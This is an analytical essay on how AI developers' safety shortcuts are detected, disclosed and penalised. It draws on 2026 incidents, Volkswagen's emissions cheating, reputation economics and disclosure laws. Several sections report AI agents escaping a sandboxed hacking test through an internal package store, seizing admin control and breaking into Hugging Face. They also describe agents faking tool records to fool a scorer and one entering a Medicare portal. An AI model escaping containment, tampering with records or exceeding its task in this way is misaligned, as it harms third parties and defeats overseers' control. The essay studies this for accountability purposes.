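The same thing could easily happen with AI incidents. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He may be right, but now that the attack has happened, it would look foreseeable to many people even if it hadn't been.

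The best protection against hindsight is to rely on records from before the event. A risk assessment, a test plan or an engineer's note about an alert shows what people thought before they knew the outcome. If Ardley's head of testing wrote in advance that dropping the long trials might let through a model that damages customers' data, nobody can dismiss the risk as obvious only afterwards.

The investigator should also collect the warnings that led to nothing. Ignoring the one alert that preceded a disaster is a more ordinary mistake than it looks if the developer receives 500 similar alerts a month, but much harder to excuse if it receives two a year.

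### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to break into a piece of software, and turned off the filters that normally block such work so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The models worked as agents in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran internally. Agents found a way out through this store and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

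#### What happened to the evidence

On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. In their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they list eleven kinds of material and warn that courts could penalise OpenAI for failing to keep them. One item covers any complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards for testing. These records are the most likely place to find evidence of a shortcut, because they would show whether staff had asked for more protection and not got it.

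Containing an attack can destroy evidence of it. In its technical report, OpenAI describes wiping and reinstalling machines that the agents had compromised and rebuilding whole systems. That was sensible, but an investigator would want to know whether OpenAI copied the disks first. OpenAI also locked away the research model, which preserved it but prevented METR's team from questioning it.

The agents were another threat to the evidence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found faked tool records in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined, all of them small tests of the technique. They thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the main record of their messages, but couldn't rule it out, because agents had gained administrator access to the system holding that record by the day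 before OpenAI copied it.

#### The dates

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for others, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
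| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found the takeover, rebuilt the service and blocked the routes they knew of; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Got out by another route and attacked Hugging Face from 11 July | Did not notice the attack |
| 16–17 July | | After Hugging Face announced an intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer |
| 19–21 July | Broke into OpenAI's own systems | An alert on the 19th led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack on the 20th; it told Hugging Face that day and the public on the 21st |

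OpenAI therefore learned of the attack nine days after it began, and only because agents had set off an alarm by doing something else. It might have found out soon anyway, because Hugging Face's own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

#### The safeguards

The main safeguard was isolation, and it failed. Turning off the filters was less serious than it looks, because filters that block hacking would have prevented OpenAI from measuring how well its models could hack.

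The lack of monitoring is a better candidate for a shortcut. OpenAI already had systems that read its agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had used them mainly on internal coding rather than on research tests like this one. OpenAI has since estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

An investigator could call the gap a shortcut only if an earlier promise or legal duty covered it. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports California's allegation that OpenAI had assured the public that such testing took place under strict controls and constant oversight. If OpenAI did say that about these tests, the missing monitoring fell short of that assurance.

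#### Would a careful developer have had the same incident?

There is a fair case that the incident might have happened even without a shortcut. The agents escaped in July through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, just after OpenAI had blocked every route it had found. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models hacked real systems during testing, and OpenAI has said in response to California's lawsuit that every major laboratory faces this problem.

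Similar incidents at other developers don't settle whether a shortcut caused this one. Even careful developers may be unable to avoid such incidents, or all the developers may have been taking the same shortcuts to keep up with each other. The comparison would be more informative if the investigator knew which developers had isolated and monitored their tests properly.

The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to defend than the original flaw. Two days earlier, OpenAI had discovered that its agents had taken over Artifactory, using another flaw that nobody had known about. A careful developer could have suspected that the agents would look for more flaws, even without predicting what the next one would be. It could have paused testing until it had removed the agents' access to Artifactory, as OpenAI did after the attack.

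OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the agents' messages at the time. It also concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. If the leaders didn't understand the danger, resuming was a bad mistake, but not a decision to trade safety for speed. Notes from 5 to 7 July could settle whether they made that trade, if they show who approved the restart, whether anyone asked for a longer pause, and whether a deadline came up.

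The test also made trouble more likely. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Agents with impossible tasks kept looking for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues cite ExploitGym's estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. An investigator should find out whether OpenAI knew this before July, since removing broken tasks would have been an easy precaution.

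Wijk and colleagues cannot answer most of these questions. OpenAI asked them about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. Their scope excluded whether the safeguards were adequate and how OpenAI responded. Their investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, including that many joined the attack while recognising it was outside their task. It contains little about what OpenAI's managers decided.

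#### Defect, shortcut or concealment?

| | Public evidence | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | A way out of a supposedly sealed environment; impossible tasks; models that attacked an outside company to get a better score | Very little, since OpenAI reports all of this itself |
| Possible shortcut | Leaving the test running on 27 June; resuming on 7 July; not monitoring the agents' reasoning | What OpenAI had promised, and why staff made these decisions |
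| Concealment | None for the attack itself, which OpenAI disclosed a day after linking it to its agents | For the escapes in May and June, which OpenAI described publicly in August, a duty to report them sooner or proof that it misled somebody about them |

One allegation could belong in either of the first two rows. The attorneys general quote a Reuters report that in earlier tests "monitoring systems had been disconnected". This could mean that staff disconnected them to save time, which could be a shortcut, or that the models did it, which would be a defect.

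### How long the incidents of 2026 stayed hidden

| Incident | When it happened | Who disclosed it, and when | Exposure lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | From 11 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July | 5 days; 10 days to the admission |
| OpenAI model posts private test results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site | By mid-May | OpenAI, 20 July | At least 10 weeks |
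| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI told the government on 10 September; the government told the public two weeks later | 84 days to the government |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | Anthropic, 30 July | 13–17 weeks for the earliest |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | May | Google confirmed it in September, after a press report | 3–5 months |

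Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* adds that OpenAI disclosed the misbehaviour of the model in the GitHub case two months after celebrating the model's mathematical achievements. The month for Google's breaches is less certain than the other dates, and comes from bzh.life's Ukrainian news article *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*.

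The table includes only incidents that became public. The lag for any incident that is still secret keeps growing, so the typical lag is probably longer than these cases suggest. The lags also cover only the incidents themselves. A shortcut that caused one would be older and might still be hidden.

#### Late discovery and late disclosure

The Medicare case shows why an investigator needs three dates instead of two. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending, and the agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after searching back through billions of agent runs. It emailed the government on 10 September.

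The agent broke in on 19 June, Australian time, so OpenAI's report came 83 days later rather than 84. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the break-in and at least 29 more to report it. It emailed the report to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it the next day.

The first delay calls for better monitoring. The Australian government's own systems also missed the intrusion, and its investigation will also examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The second delay was OpenAI's choice. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account, but admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI also says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

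Only the delay between discovering an incident and disclosing it could be concealment, because a developer can't conceal what it doesn't know. But a developer may prefer not to know. If it promised to monitor its agents and didn't, a late discovery may itself be the result of a shortcut.

OpenAI found the Medicare break-in when it reviewed older runs in response to the Hugging Face attack. Exposing one incident can therefore lead to the discovery of others, so a developer with several secrets is more vulnerable than it would be if each came out independently.

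#### Seven weeks in the lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found that the top model on its index of AI capabilities held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. Every incident in the table except the attack on Hugging Face took longer than that to become public. If a developer gains the lead through a shortcut, that lead will often have ended before anyone outside hears of a problem.

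The developer still has its money, its customers and perhaps its logs, and a court can fine it for a model that it no longer sells. The comparison matters more for lost business, because customers can't punish a model that they have already replaced. If half of Ardley's $1bn sanction were lost business, and the chance to impose that half expired after a median of seven weeks, the earlier formula would put the expected sanction at about $200m instead of $313m.

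Even that may overstate the effect. Many customers stay with the same developer when they change models, and they may trust the new model less because of the developer's past. Most models also never lead the index, and some of these incidents involved models that nobody outside the company could buy.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

All these incidents became public within about five months. Volkswagen hid a shortcut in its American diesel cars for about seven years, even though regulators tested the cars.

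From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that could recognise an official emissions test. In these tests, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds, while the steering wheel hardly moves. When the software detected these conditions, it ran the emission controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. Volkswagen later admitted that its staff had designed the software because they couldn't build a diesel engine that met the American limits and would also sell well.

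The researchers who exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating weren't looking for fraud. In 2013, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, hired a team at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of diesel cars on ordinary roads. The team drove two Volkswagens and a BMW with portable instruments on board. Its results, published in May 2014, showed that one Volkswagen had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, while the BMW had mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens passed when California's regulator tested them on rollers.

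The road results showed a defect, and the difference between the road and laboratory results suggested cheating. The BMW mostly met the limit on the road, which helped show what a careful firm could have achieved with a diesel car. But none of this proved that Volkswagen had cheated. The company blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled the cars in December 2014 for a software update that was supposed to help. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. It and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without a proper explanation.

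Volkswagen admitted the truth to the regulators on 3 September 2015, about sixteen months after the road results came out. The public learned of it two weeks later. Clear measurements hadn't been enough to get the admission. The regulators also needed leverage, which they had because Volkswagen wanted their permission to sell the next year's cars.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to criminal charges that included obstruction of justice, for documents its employees had deleted as the investigation progressed. The deletions couldn't hide the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide. Ardley's shortened testing leaves no such trace in its product, so deleting the records could hide it permanently.

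The method transfers better to shortcuts that change how a model behaves. An outsider could compare a model's answers on a recognisable safety test with its answers to the same requests during ordinary work. A large gap would be a reason to investigate, but, as with the cars, it wouldn't show that anyone had intended it, because models can learn to recognise tests without their developers wanting them to. Nobody outside OpenAI could have run this comparison on the research model that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI never released it.

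### When developers have to report an incident

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents: mainly deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, but also a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
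| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same incidents | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice, for developers that sign it | Serious incidents, sorted by type | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

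The fixed deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident or of its model's part in it, so they limit how long it can take to report an incident but not how long it can take to discover one. If all of them had applied to the Medicare break-in, and OpenAI first knew of it on 12 August, New York's deadline would have fallen on 15 August, the European code's five-day limit on 17 August and California's on 27 August. Under any of these, a government would have been told at least two weeks earlier. If OpenAI had never reviewed its old runs, none of the deadlines would have started to run.

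The break-in probably wouldn't have counted under either state's law, because it injured nobody. Even the Hugging Face attack may not count. Transformer quotes the policy expert Mackenzie Arnold as saying that it seemingly wouldn't qualify as a reportable incident in California, New York or Illinois. California's rule on deceptive models comes closest to applying, since some agents tampered with their records. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and saw no case where they reasoned about deceiving people. OpenAI could also argue that the tampering didn't materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

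CNA explains that US law imposes no general duty to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour before it causes concrete harm. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and state laws cover leaks of certain personal data. An agent that escapes its test environment, browses the internet and takes nothing would normally trigger neither requirement.

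California requires the largest developers to send its emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Transformer reports that the summaries are confidential, that the law sets no minimum for what they must contain, and that a single adviser reviews them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the state still has to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents.

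Cases that nobody has to report are often the most useful for preventing harm. When OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 26 May, they hadn't yet attacked anyone. If California had required a report within fifteen days whenever a developer saw an agent escape from a hacking test, OpenAI would have had to file one around 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator could then have asked what OpenAI had changed before it continued testing.

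Such a rule would need a threshold, because one adviser couldn't read about every agent that tries a blocked connection. It would also put the heaviest burden on developers that monitor their agents well, since they would find the most to report. A developer that monitored nothing would have a clean record until another company, like Hugging Face, discovered the intruder. Lawmakers could reduce this advantage by requiring developers to monitor dangerous tests and to log when each alert arrived and who dealt with it.

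## Whether customers and investors punish exposed shortcuts

Customers and investors can punish a developer without waiting for a regulator. Customers can buy from a rival, and investors can pay less for the developer's shares or charge more for loans. An earlier example assumed that lost business made up half of Ardley's $1bn sanction. In other industries, lost business has ranged from several times the fines to almost nothing, and the difference seems to depend largely on who was harmed.

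### Why a good name can be worth more than cheating

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a seller will keep a promise that no court enforces. In their model, buyers can't judge quality before they buy, but they discover it afterwards and tell each other. A seller that cheats makes one large profit and then loses all its future customers, so it will keep its promise only if its future profits are worth more than that gain. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of making a good product, the seller has no future profit to lose, so it cheats even though every customer will hear about it.

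Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, works out how far above cost the price has to be. In the 1980 working-paper version, Shapiro gives this condition:

*p* ≥ *c* + *r* × (*c* − *c*₀)

Here *p* is the price, *c* is the cost of the promised quality, *c*₀ is the cost of the lowest quality the seller could get away with, and *r* is the interest rate between one purchase and the next. Suppose Ardley spends $80 to provide a yearly subscription to its model with all the safety work and $50 without it, and the interest rate is 10%. The price then has to be at least $83. At that price, an honest Ardley earns $3 a year forever, which is worth $33 today, while a cheating Ardley earns $83 − $50 = $33 once and then has to leave the market.

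This assumes that customers always discover the cheating within a year. Shapiro notes that some attributes are hard to detect even after purchase, and gives safety features as an example. If customers have only some chance of discovering the truth each year, the necessary profit margin is *r* × (*c* − *c*₀) divided by that chance:

| Chance per year that customers find out | Necessary margin | Necessary price |
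|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3 | $83 |
| 50% | $6 | $86 |
| 10% | $30 | $110 |
| 1% | $300 | $380 |

A fixed delay has a similar effect. If customers always found out but took seven years, roughly as long as Volkswagen hid its software, the margin would have to be about $28. Reputation can therefore work well for qualities that customers notice quickly, but hardly at all for those they may never notice.

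Customers may refuse to pay the higher price, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue, but other profits could still give a developer something to lose. If Ardley earns $30 a year per customer because its model is fast, exposure would put that profit at risk, provided that customers would leave over a safety shortcut.

A legal minimum standard would make reputation more effective. If a regulator could enforce enough safety work to raise the minimum cost from $50 to $70, Ardley would save only $10 per customer by cheating, and the necessary margin in the 10% row would fall from $30 to $10.

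Klein and Leffler add that a seller also has something to lose if it has paid for assets that would be worthless to anyone else. Ardley's brand is a better guarantee of this kind than a data centre, which it could rent to a rival. They also note that cheating becomes more tempting if customers forget or if new, uninformed ones keep arriving. A fast-growing AI market has many customers who never heard about earlier scandals.

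### Good news and bad news

A developer's incentives also depend on what kind of news reaches its customers. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2013), in *Reputation for Quality*, model a firm whose product quality is either high or low. Buyers see neither the quality nor what the firm invests in it. The firm's reputation is the probability buyers assign to its quality being high, and the price rises and falls with that probability. Quality stays the same until the technology changes, and the firm's investment at that moment determines the chance that its new quality is high.

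In a 2010 working-paper version, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn compare two cases. In the first, buyers learn only from breakthroughs that a low-quality product could never achieve. A breakthrough raises any firm's reputation to 100%, so a firm at 90% gains 10 points and a firm at 20% gains 80. The firm with the worse reputation therefore has more reason to invest. In the second case, buyers learn only from breakdowns that a high-quality product never has. A breakdown reduces any firm's reputation to zero, so the firm at 90% loses far more than the firm at 20%. Here the firm with the better reputation invests, while the other may stop investing. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite evidence that an eBay seller who gets negative feedback becomes more likely to get more of it and to leave the site.

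AI safety mostly produces bad news, because journalists rarely report that a model stayed inside its test environment. The threat of exposure should therefore work best on developers whose customers trust them. After an exposure, a developer may do less safety work because it has little reputation left to protect. A favourable audit would be good news and could give such a developer a reason to rebuild its reputation. *AI as a Credence Good* has a related result, in which standard certificates help by increasing the share of users who can recognise and reward quality.

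Real AI incidents are less conclusive than the breakdowns in this example, because careful developers have them too. When signals are imperfect and investment is cheap, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find an equilibrium in which a firm with a very high reputation stops investing, because its customers are so sure of it that new evidence hardly changes their minds. Customers in the model also punish bad products rather than skipped work, so a shortcut that left no defect would go unpunished.

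### What exposed firms have lost

Most evidence on the size of reputational losses comes from event studies, which measure how far a company's share price falls when bad news arrives. If a share normally moves in line with the market and falls 5% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is −4%. Researchers then subtract the fines and damages that investors probably expected and treat the rest of the loss as reputational, so any error in the other estimates also affects the estimate of lost reputation.

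Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 American enforcement actions for misreported accounts from 1978 to 2002. The companies lost 38% of their market value on average when news of the misconduct came out. For a company worth $1bn, that would be $380m, which the researchers' averages would split like this:

- About $93m is a correction, because the false accounts had made the company look more valuable than it was.
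- About $33m is for expected fines and legal settlements.
- About $253m is lost reputation, meaning lower expected sales and worse terms from suppliers and lenders.

The reputational loss was more than 7.5 times all the legal penalties combined. It was larger for companies that relied more on implicit contracts, which are promises that depend on trust because they are hard to enforce in court. An AI developer's general assurances about safety are often promises of this kind.

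Companies that were caught lost $4.08 for each dollar by which they had inflated their value, which is that dollar plus $3.08 more. If only a third of such frauds come out, as research on Arthur Andersen's former clients suggests, the expected loss is about $1.36 per dollar of inflation. Even with losses this large, cheating only narrowly fails to pay, and discounting future losses would narrow the margin further. Karpoff and colleagues stress that their results cover only companies that got caught. They very roughly estimate that 40–80% of frauds are detected, but they base this on how many companies corrected their own accounts, which leaves out frauds that nobody ever corrected.

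Customers seem to punish polluters much less. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost market value when news of a violation broke, but only about as much as they paid in legal penalties. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, they collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, measured abnormal returns over two days around the first press report, and compared them with the fines documented for 148 of the violations. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. In more recent data, they found smaller share-price falls and again no significant reputational penalty on average.

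These studies differ in period, method and type of misconduct. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) compares different kinds of misconduct within one system. British financial regulators announced a case only when they imposed the penalty, so investors learned of the misconduct and the fine on the same day. American cases often involve several announcements over months or years, which makes the total effect harder to measure.

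Armour and colleagues found that reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines (ten times in an earlier version of the study). But the losses followed misconduct that harmed customers or investors, not misconduct that harmed third parties. This makes sense if a reputational penalty consists of people changing how they deal with a firm, because someone who never did business with the firm has none to take away. In a VoxEU column, the researchers conclude that regulators should impose much larger penalties when misconduct harms third parties.

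Reputational losses were nine times the fines partly because British fines were small at the time. According to the column, later fines for manipulating interest rates and currency markets were far larger. The same reputational loss would be a smaller multiple of a larger fine, so the contrast between customers and third parties is more useful than the exact figure.

### Which AI shortcuts would cost a developer customers

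Applied to AI, the distinction suggests something like this:

| What follows from the shortcut | Who suffers first | Lost business to expect |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives unreliable answers or deletes a customer's records | Customers | Large, once they connect it to the developer |
| A developer hides how weak its security is, and its investors find out | Investors | Large, through worse terms for funding |
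| A test agent breaks into another company | Third parties | Small, unless customers fear the same |
| A criminal uses the model for a cyberattack or to build a weapon | Third parties | Small |

Suppose Ardley's legal penalty is $100m. If its shortcut hurt customers and the lost business came to nine times that amount, the total sanction would be $1bn and the expected sanction $313m. If the shortcut hurt only third parties and no customers left, the total would be $100m and the expected sanction about $31m. Ardley gains $500m from the shortcut in either case. Market penalties would therefore be weakest for the shortcuts that endanger the most people, because most of the victims of a large cyberattack or an engineered disease would never have been Ardley's customers.

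Unlike pollution, some of the harm that AI agents do to third parties may also be evidence about the product. A factory that poisons a river can still make good paint, but an agent that ignores its limits and breaks into a stranger's network might also ignore them on a customer's network. Customers could still reasonably discount that evidence if the developer had switched off its filters for a test, as OpenAI had before the attack on Hugging Face.

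#### When the customers are businesses

Many people use AI through another company's product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this arrangement for ordinary errors. One provider supplies a model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or faces penalties. The provider loses nothing directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

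The provider first chooses how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency can add its own safety training before they all compete for customers.

Competition makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others, but much of this advantage disappears when they all invest in safety. But adding more agencies can reduce each one's investment, because each then has less profit to protect.

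The provider may invest too little in safety because it gets only part of the benefit. Suppose extra safety work costs it $6m and saves ten agencies $1m each, so the work is worth doing overall. If the provider can recover only half of the $10m savings through higher fees, it would lose $1m and so doesn't do the work. A minimum safety requirement could correct this, although Tsoy notes that a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

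Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk, so these results apply only to the table's first row. In the model, the agencies also know how much the provider has invested when they negotiate the fee. If the provider could hide this, it would get the same fee whether or not it invested, so it would have no reason in the model to invest. Ardley is in roughly that position when it sells an AI model tested for four weeks as one tested for ten.

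### OpenAI's business after the incidents of 2026

OpenAI reportedly kept growing after the public learned in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In mid-August, the Business Times reported that the company's revenue run rate had passed $40bn (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, 2026). Axios, relying on unnamed sources, reported annual recurring revenue of nearly $70bn at the end of September. Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30bn from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852bn in March.

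The revenue figures are uncertain, because an increase of about 75% in under seven weeks would be extraordinary and the two reports may measure revenue differently. The valuation is what OpenAI was asking for in a deal that had not been completed. The number of users would be an even weaker guide, because it counts a student with a free account the same as a bank with a large contract.

Still, the reports give no sign of customers or investors leaving in large numbers. Rapid revenue growth could hide a penalty, though. If OpenAI's annual revenue reached $70bn but would have reached $75bn without the attack, for example, the attack cost it $5bn a year. Revenue also takes time to reflect lost customers, because a company that signed a one-year contract in June keeps paying until the next June even if it has already decided to leave.

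Customers who left OpenAI over the attack might also not have found a developer with a better record, because Anthropic, Google and Meta had reported similar break-ins by their own models. The attack also mainly hurt third parties, and Armour and colleagues found no reputational loss for that kind of harm.

#### How to look for a penalty

An event study would be difficult. OpenAI's shares weren't publicly traded when the attack came out, and the news came out in stages: Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI's admission, the technical reports and finally California's lawsuit. Google's parent company is listed, but AI models are only part of its business. For a company worth $3 trillion, a $1bn loss is about 0.03% of its value, which would be too small to distinguish from normal daily changes in its share price.

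General surveys show that people distrust companies with AI, but not whether they would stop buying from a particular developer over a particular shortcut. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of Americans and 55% of the AI experts surveyed had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Investors may struggle to judge a shortcut even if they want to. In the survey of venture-capital practitioners described earlier, only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on responsible AI.

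A survey could better estimate how much customers punish an exposed shortcut by asking people who buy software for large companies to choose between two invented developers. One would have concealed a shortcut, and the researchers would vary its price and who had been harmed. The developers would otherwise be identical. If half the buyers chose the developer with the shortcut at a 10% discount, the typical buyer would need a discount of roughly 10% to accept what it had done. Buyers may be stricter in a survey than when spending their own budgets, though.

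Contract renewals would be better evidence. A researcher with access to purchasing records could compare customers whose contracts expired in the month before 21 July, when OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, with those whose contracts expired in the month after. If 94% renewed before and 90% after, while renewals at other developers didn't change, the drop of four percentage points would be a reasonable estimate of the immediate penalty. Government tenders could also provide evidence if agencies gave their reasons for rejecting a developer or started to demand test logs. Nobody seems to have published a study of this kind on the 2026 incidents.

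Without such evidence, I wouldn't count on lost business to be most of the penalty for a shortcut that hurts third parties. Exposed developers may lose some business, but a developer deciding whether to cut its testing will see that OpenAI's reported revenue went up.

### When rivals share the blame

Customers may also blame developers that did nothing wrong. Klein and Leffler point out that if buyers can't tell which firm made a product, one firm's poor quality reduces sales for the whole industry. AI buyers know which developer made their model but don't know which developers did the safety work, so an exposed shortcut at one could make them suspect the others.

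In *Firms and Collective Reputation* (2023), Rüdiger Bachmann, Gabriel Ehrlich and colleagues found this kind of effect after the Volkswagen scandal. They compared American sales of other German carmakers, such as BMW and Mercedes-Benz, with sales of carmakers from elsewhere. The German companies lost sales worth several billion dollars, and their share prices also fell. BMW lost sales even though the BMW included in the road tests that exposed Volkswagen had mostly passed.

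Buyers who distrusted all German diesels in 2015 were unfair to some companies, but their suspicion may have been partly justified. In 2020 Daimler, which then owned Mercedes-Benz, agreed to pay about $1.5bn to settle American allegations that its diesel cars had also cheated on emissions tests.

Shared blame weakens the punishment for the developer that took the shortcut. Suppose Ardley's exposure costs the industry $1bn in lost business. Ardley loses the whole amount if customers blame only Ardley, but $200m if they blame Ardley and four other developers equally. At Ardley's usual rates, the expected sanction then falls from $313m to about $63m. Ardley could encourage customers to spread the blame by saying that every laboratory has the same problem. OpenAI said this in its response to California's lawsuit, and it may well be true.

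Rivals will be less willing to expose each other if they expect to share the blame. Suppose a rival suspects that Ardley cut its testing. Exposing this would win the rival $60m of Ardley's business, but general distrust of AI would cost it $80m, so it says nothing. If publishing tamper-evident logs of its own testing reduced that loss to $20m, it would gain a net $40m by exposing Ardley. Good records could therefore give careful developers a commercial reason to expose careless ones.

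On the other hand, shared blame gives rivals a reason to prevent shortcuts. If five rivals would each lose $80m from Ardley's exposure, and the chance of exposure is one in three, their combined expected loss is about $133m. A joint inspection scheme that cost $60m and stopped such shortcuts would be worth it for the group. But no single rival would pay for the scheme, because each expects to lose only about $27m.

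The American nuclear industry set up a scheme like this after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979. Another accident at any plant could have turned the public against every plant, so the companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect them. The institute keeps each plant's rating confidential. An AI institute run the same way might persuade Ardley to restore its ten weeks of testing, but if Ardley refused, its customers would probably not hear about it.

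## Proving a shortcut in law and setting the penalty

If Ardley's customers stay after its shortcut comes out, most of the sanction has to come from courts and regulators. The proof required differs a lot between laws, and the breach that is easiest to prove carries one of the smallest fines.

### What the other side has to prove

| Route | What has to be proved | Must the developer have known? |
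|---|---|---|
| SB 53, broken framework | The developer made a promise in its published framework and didn't keep it | No |
| SB 53, false statement | The developer made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following its framework | Not strictly, but the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Consumer law | A claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them | Usually not, though some payments depend on it |
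| False statements to investors | A false statement that mattered to investors, made in connection with a sale of securities | For fraud, it must have known or been reckless; for some other claims, no |
| Negligence | The developer owed a duty of care, took too little care and so caused harm | No, but the harm must have been foreseeable |
| Public nuisance | The developer unreasonably interfered with the safety or rights of the public at large | Depends on the state and the type of case |
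| EU AI Act | The developer broke one of the Act's duties, such as evaluating its model for severe risks | No, but a fine requires at least negligence |

SB 53 is the law best suited to a concealed shortcut, because a developer violates it by breaking its own published framework. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue has to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. If it materially changes the framework, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. To fine Ardley, California's attorney general would need the framework, which commits the company to ten weeks of testing, and the calendar showing that it tested for four. He wouldn't have to show that the model had a defect, that anyone suffered harm or that a manager knew.

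However, the attack on Hugging Face fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has since asked California to extend it to models in training or testing. Its proposal concerns incidents in which a model could break through another organisation's security and expose confidential information, which does not include cutting a test schedule.

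The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, could bring a case against Ardley over its claim that it had tested "in line with its framework". The FTC doesn't have to prove that Ardley meant to deceive anyone, but it does have to show that the claim mattered to customers, which would be easier if a bank had asked about testing before it signed. A first case usually ends in an order to stop, with no fine. To recover customers' money afterwards, the FTC has to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It can normally seek fines of over $50,000 per violation only if the company breaks the order.

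Investors who allege fraud have a harder case because they must show that Ardley knew its statement was false or was reckless about it. An email from management cancelling the long trials would help them a great deal. If Ardley sold shares to the public, though, buyers could sue over a material falsehood in the offering document without proving that Ardley knew about it. In either case, Ardley's lawyers would argue that "extensively tested" is a vague boast that no investor relies on.

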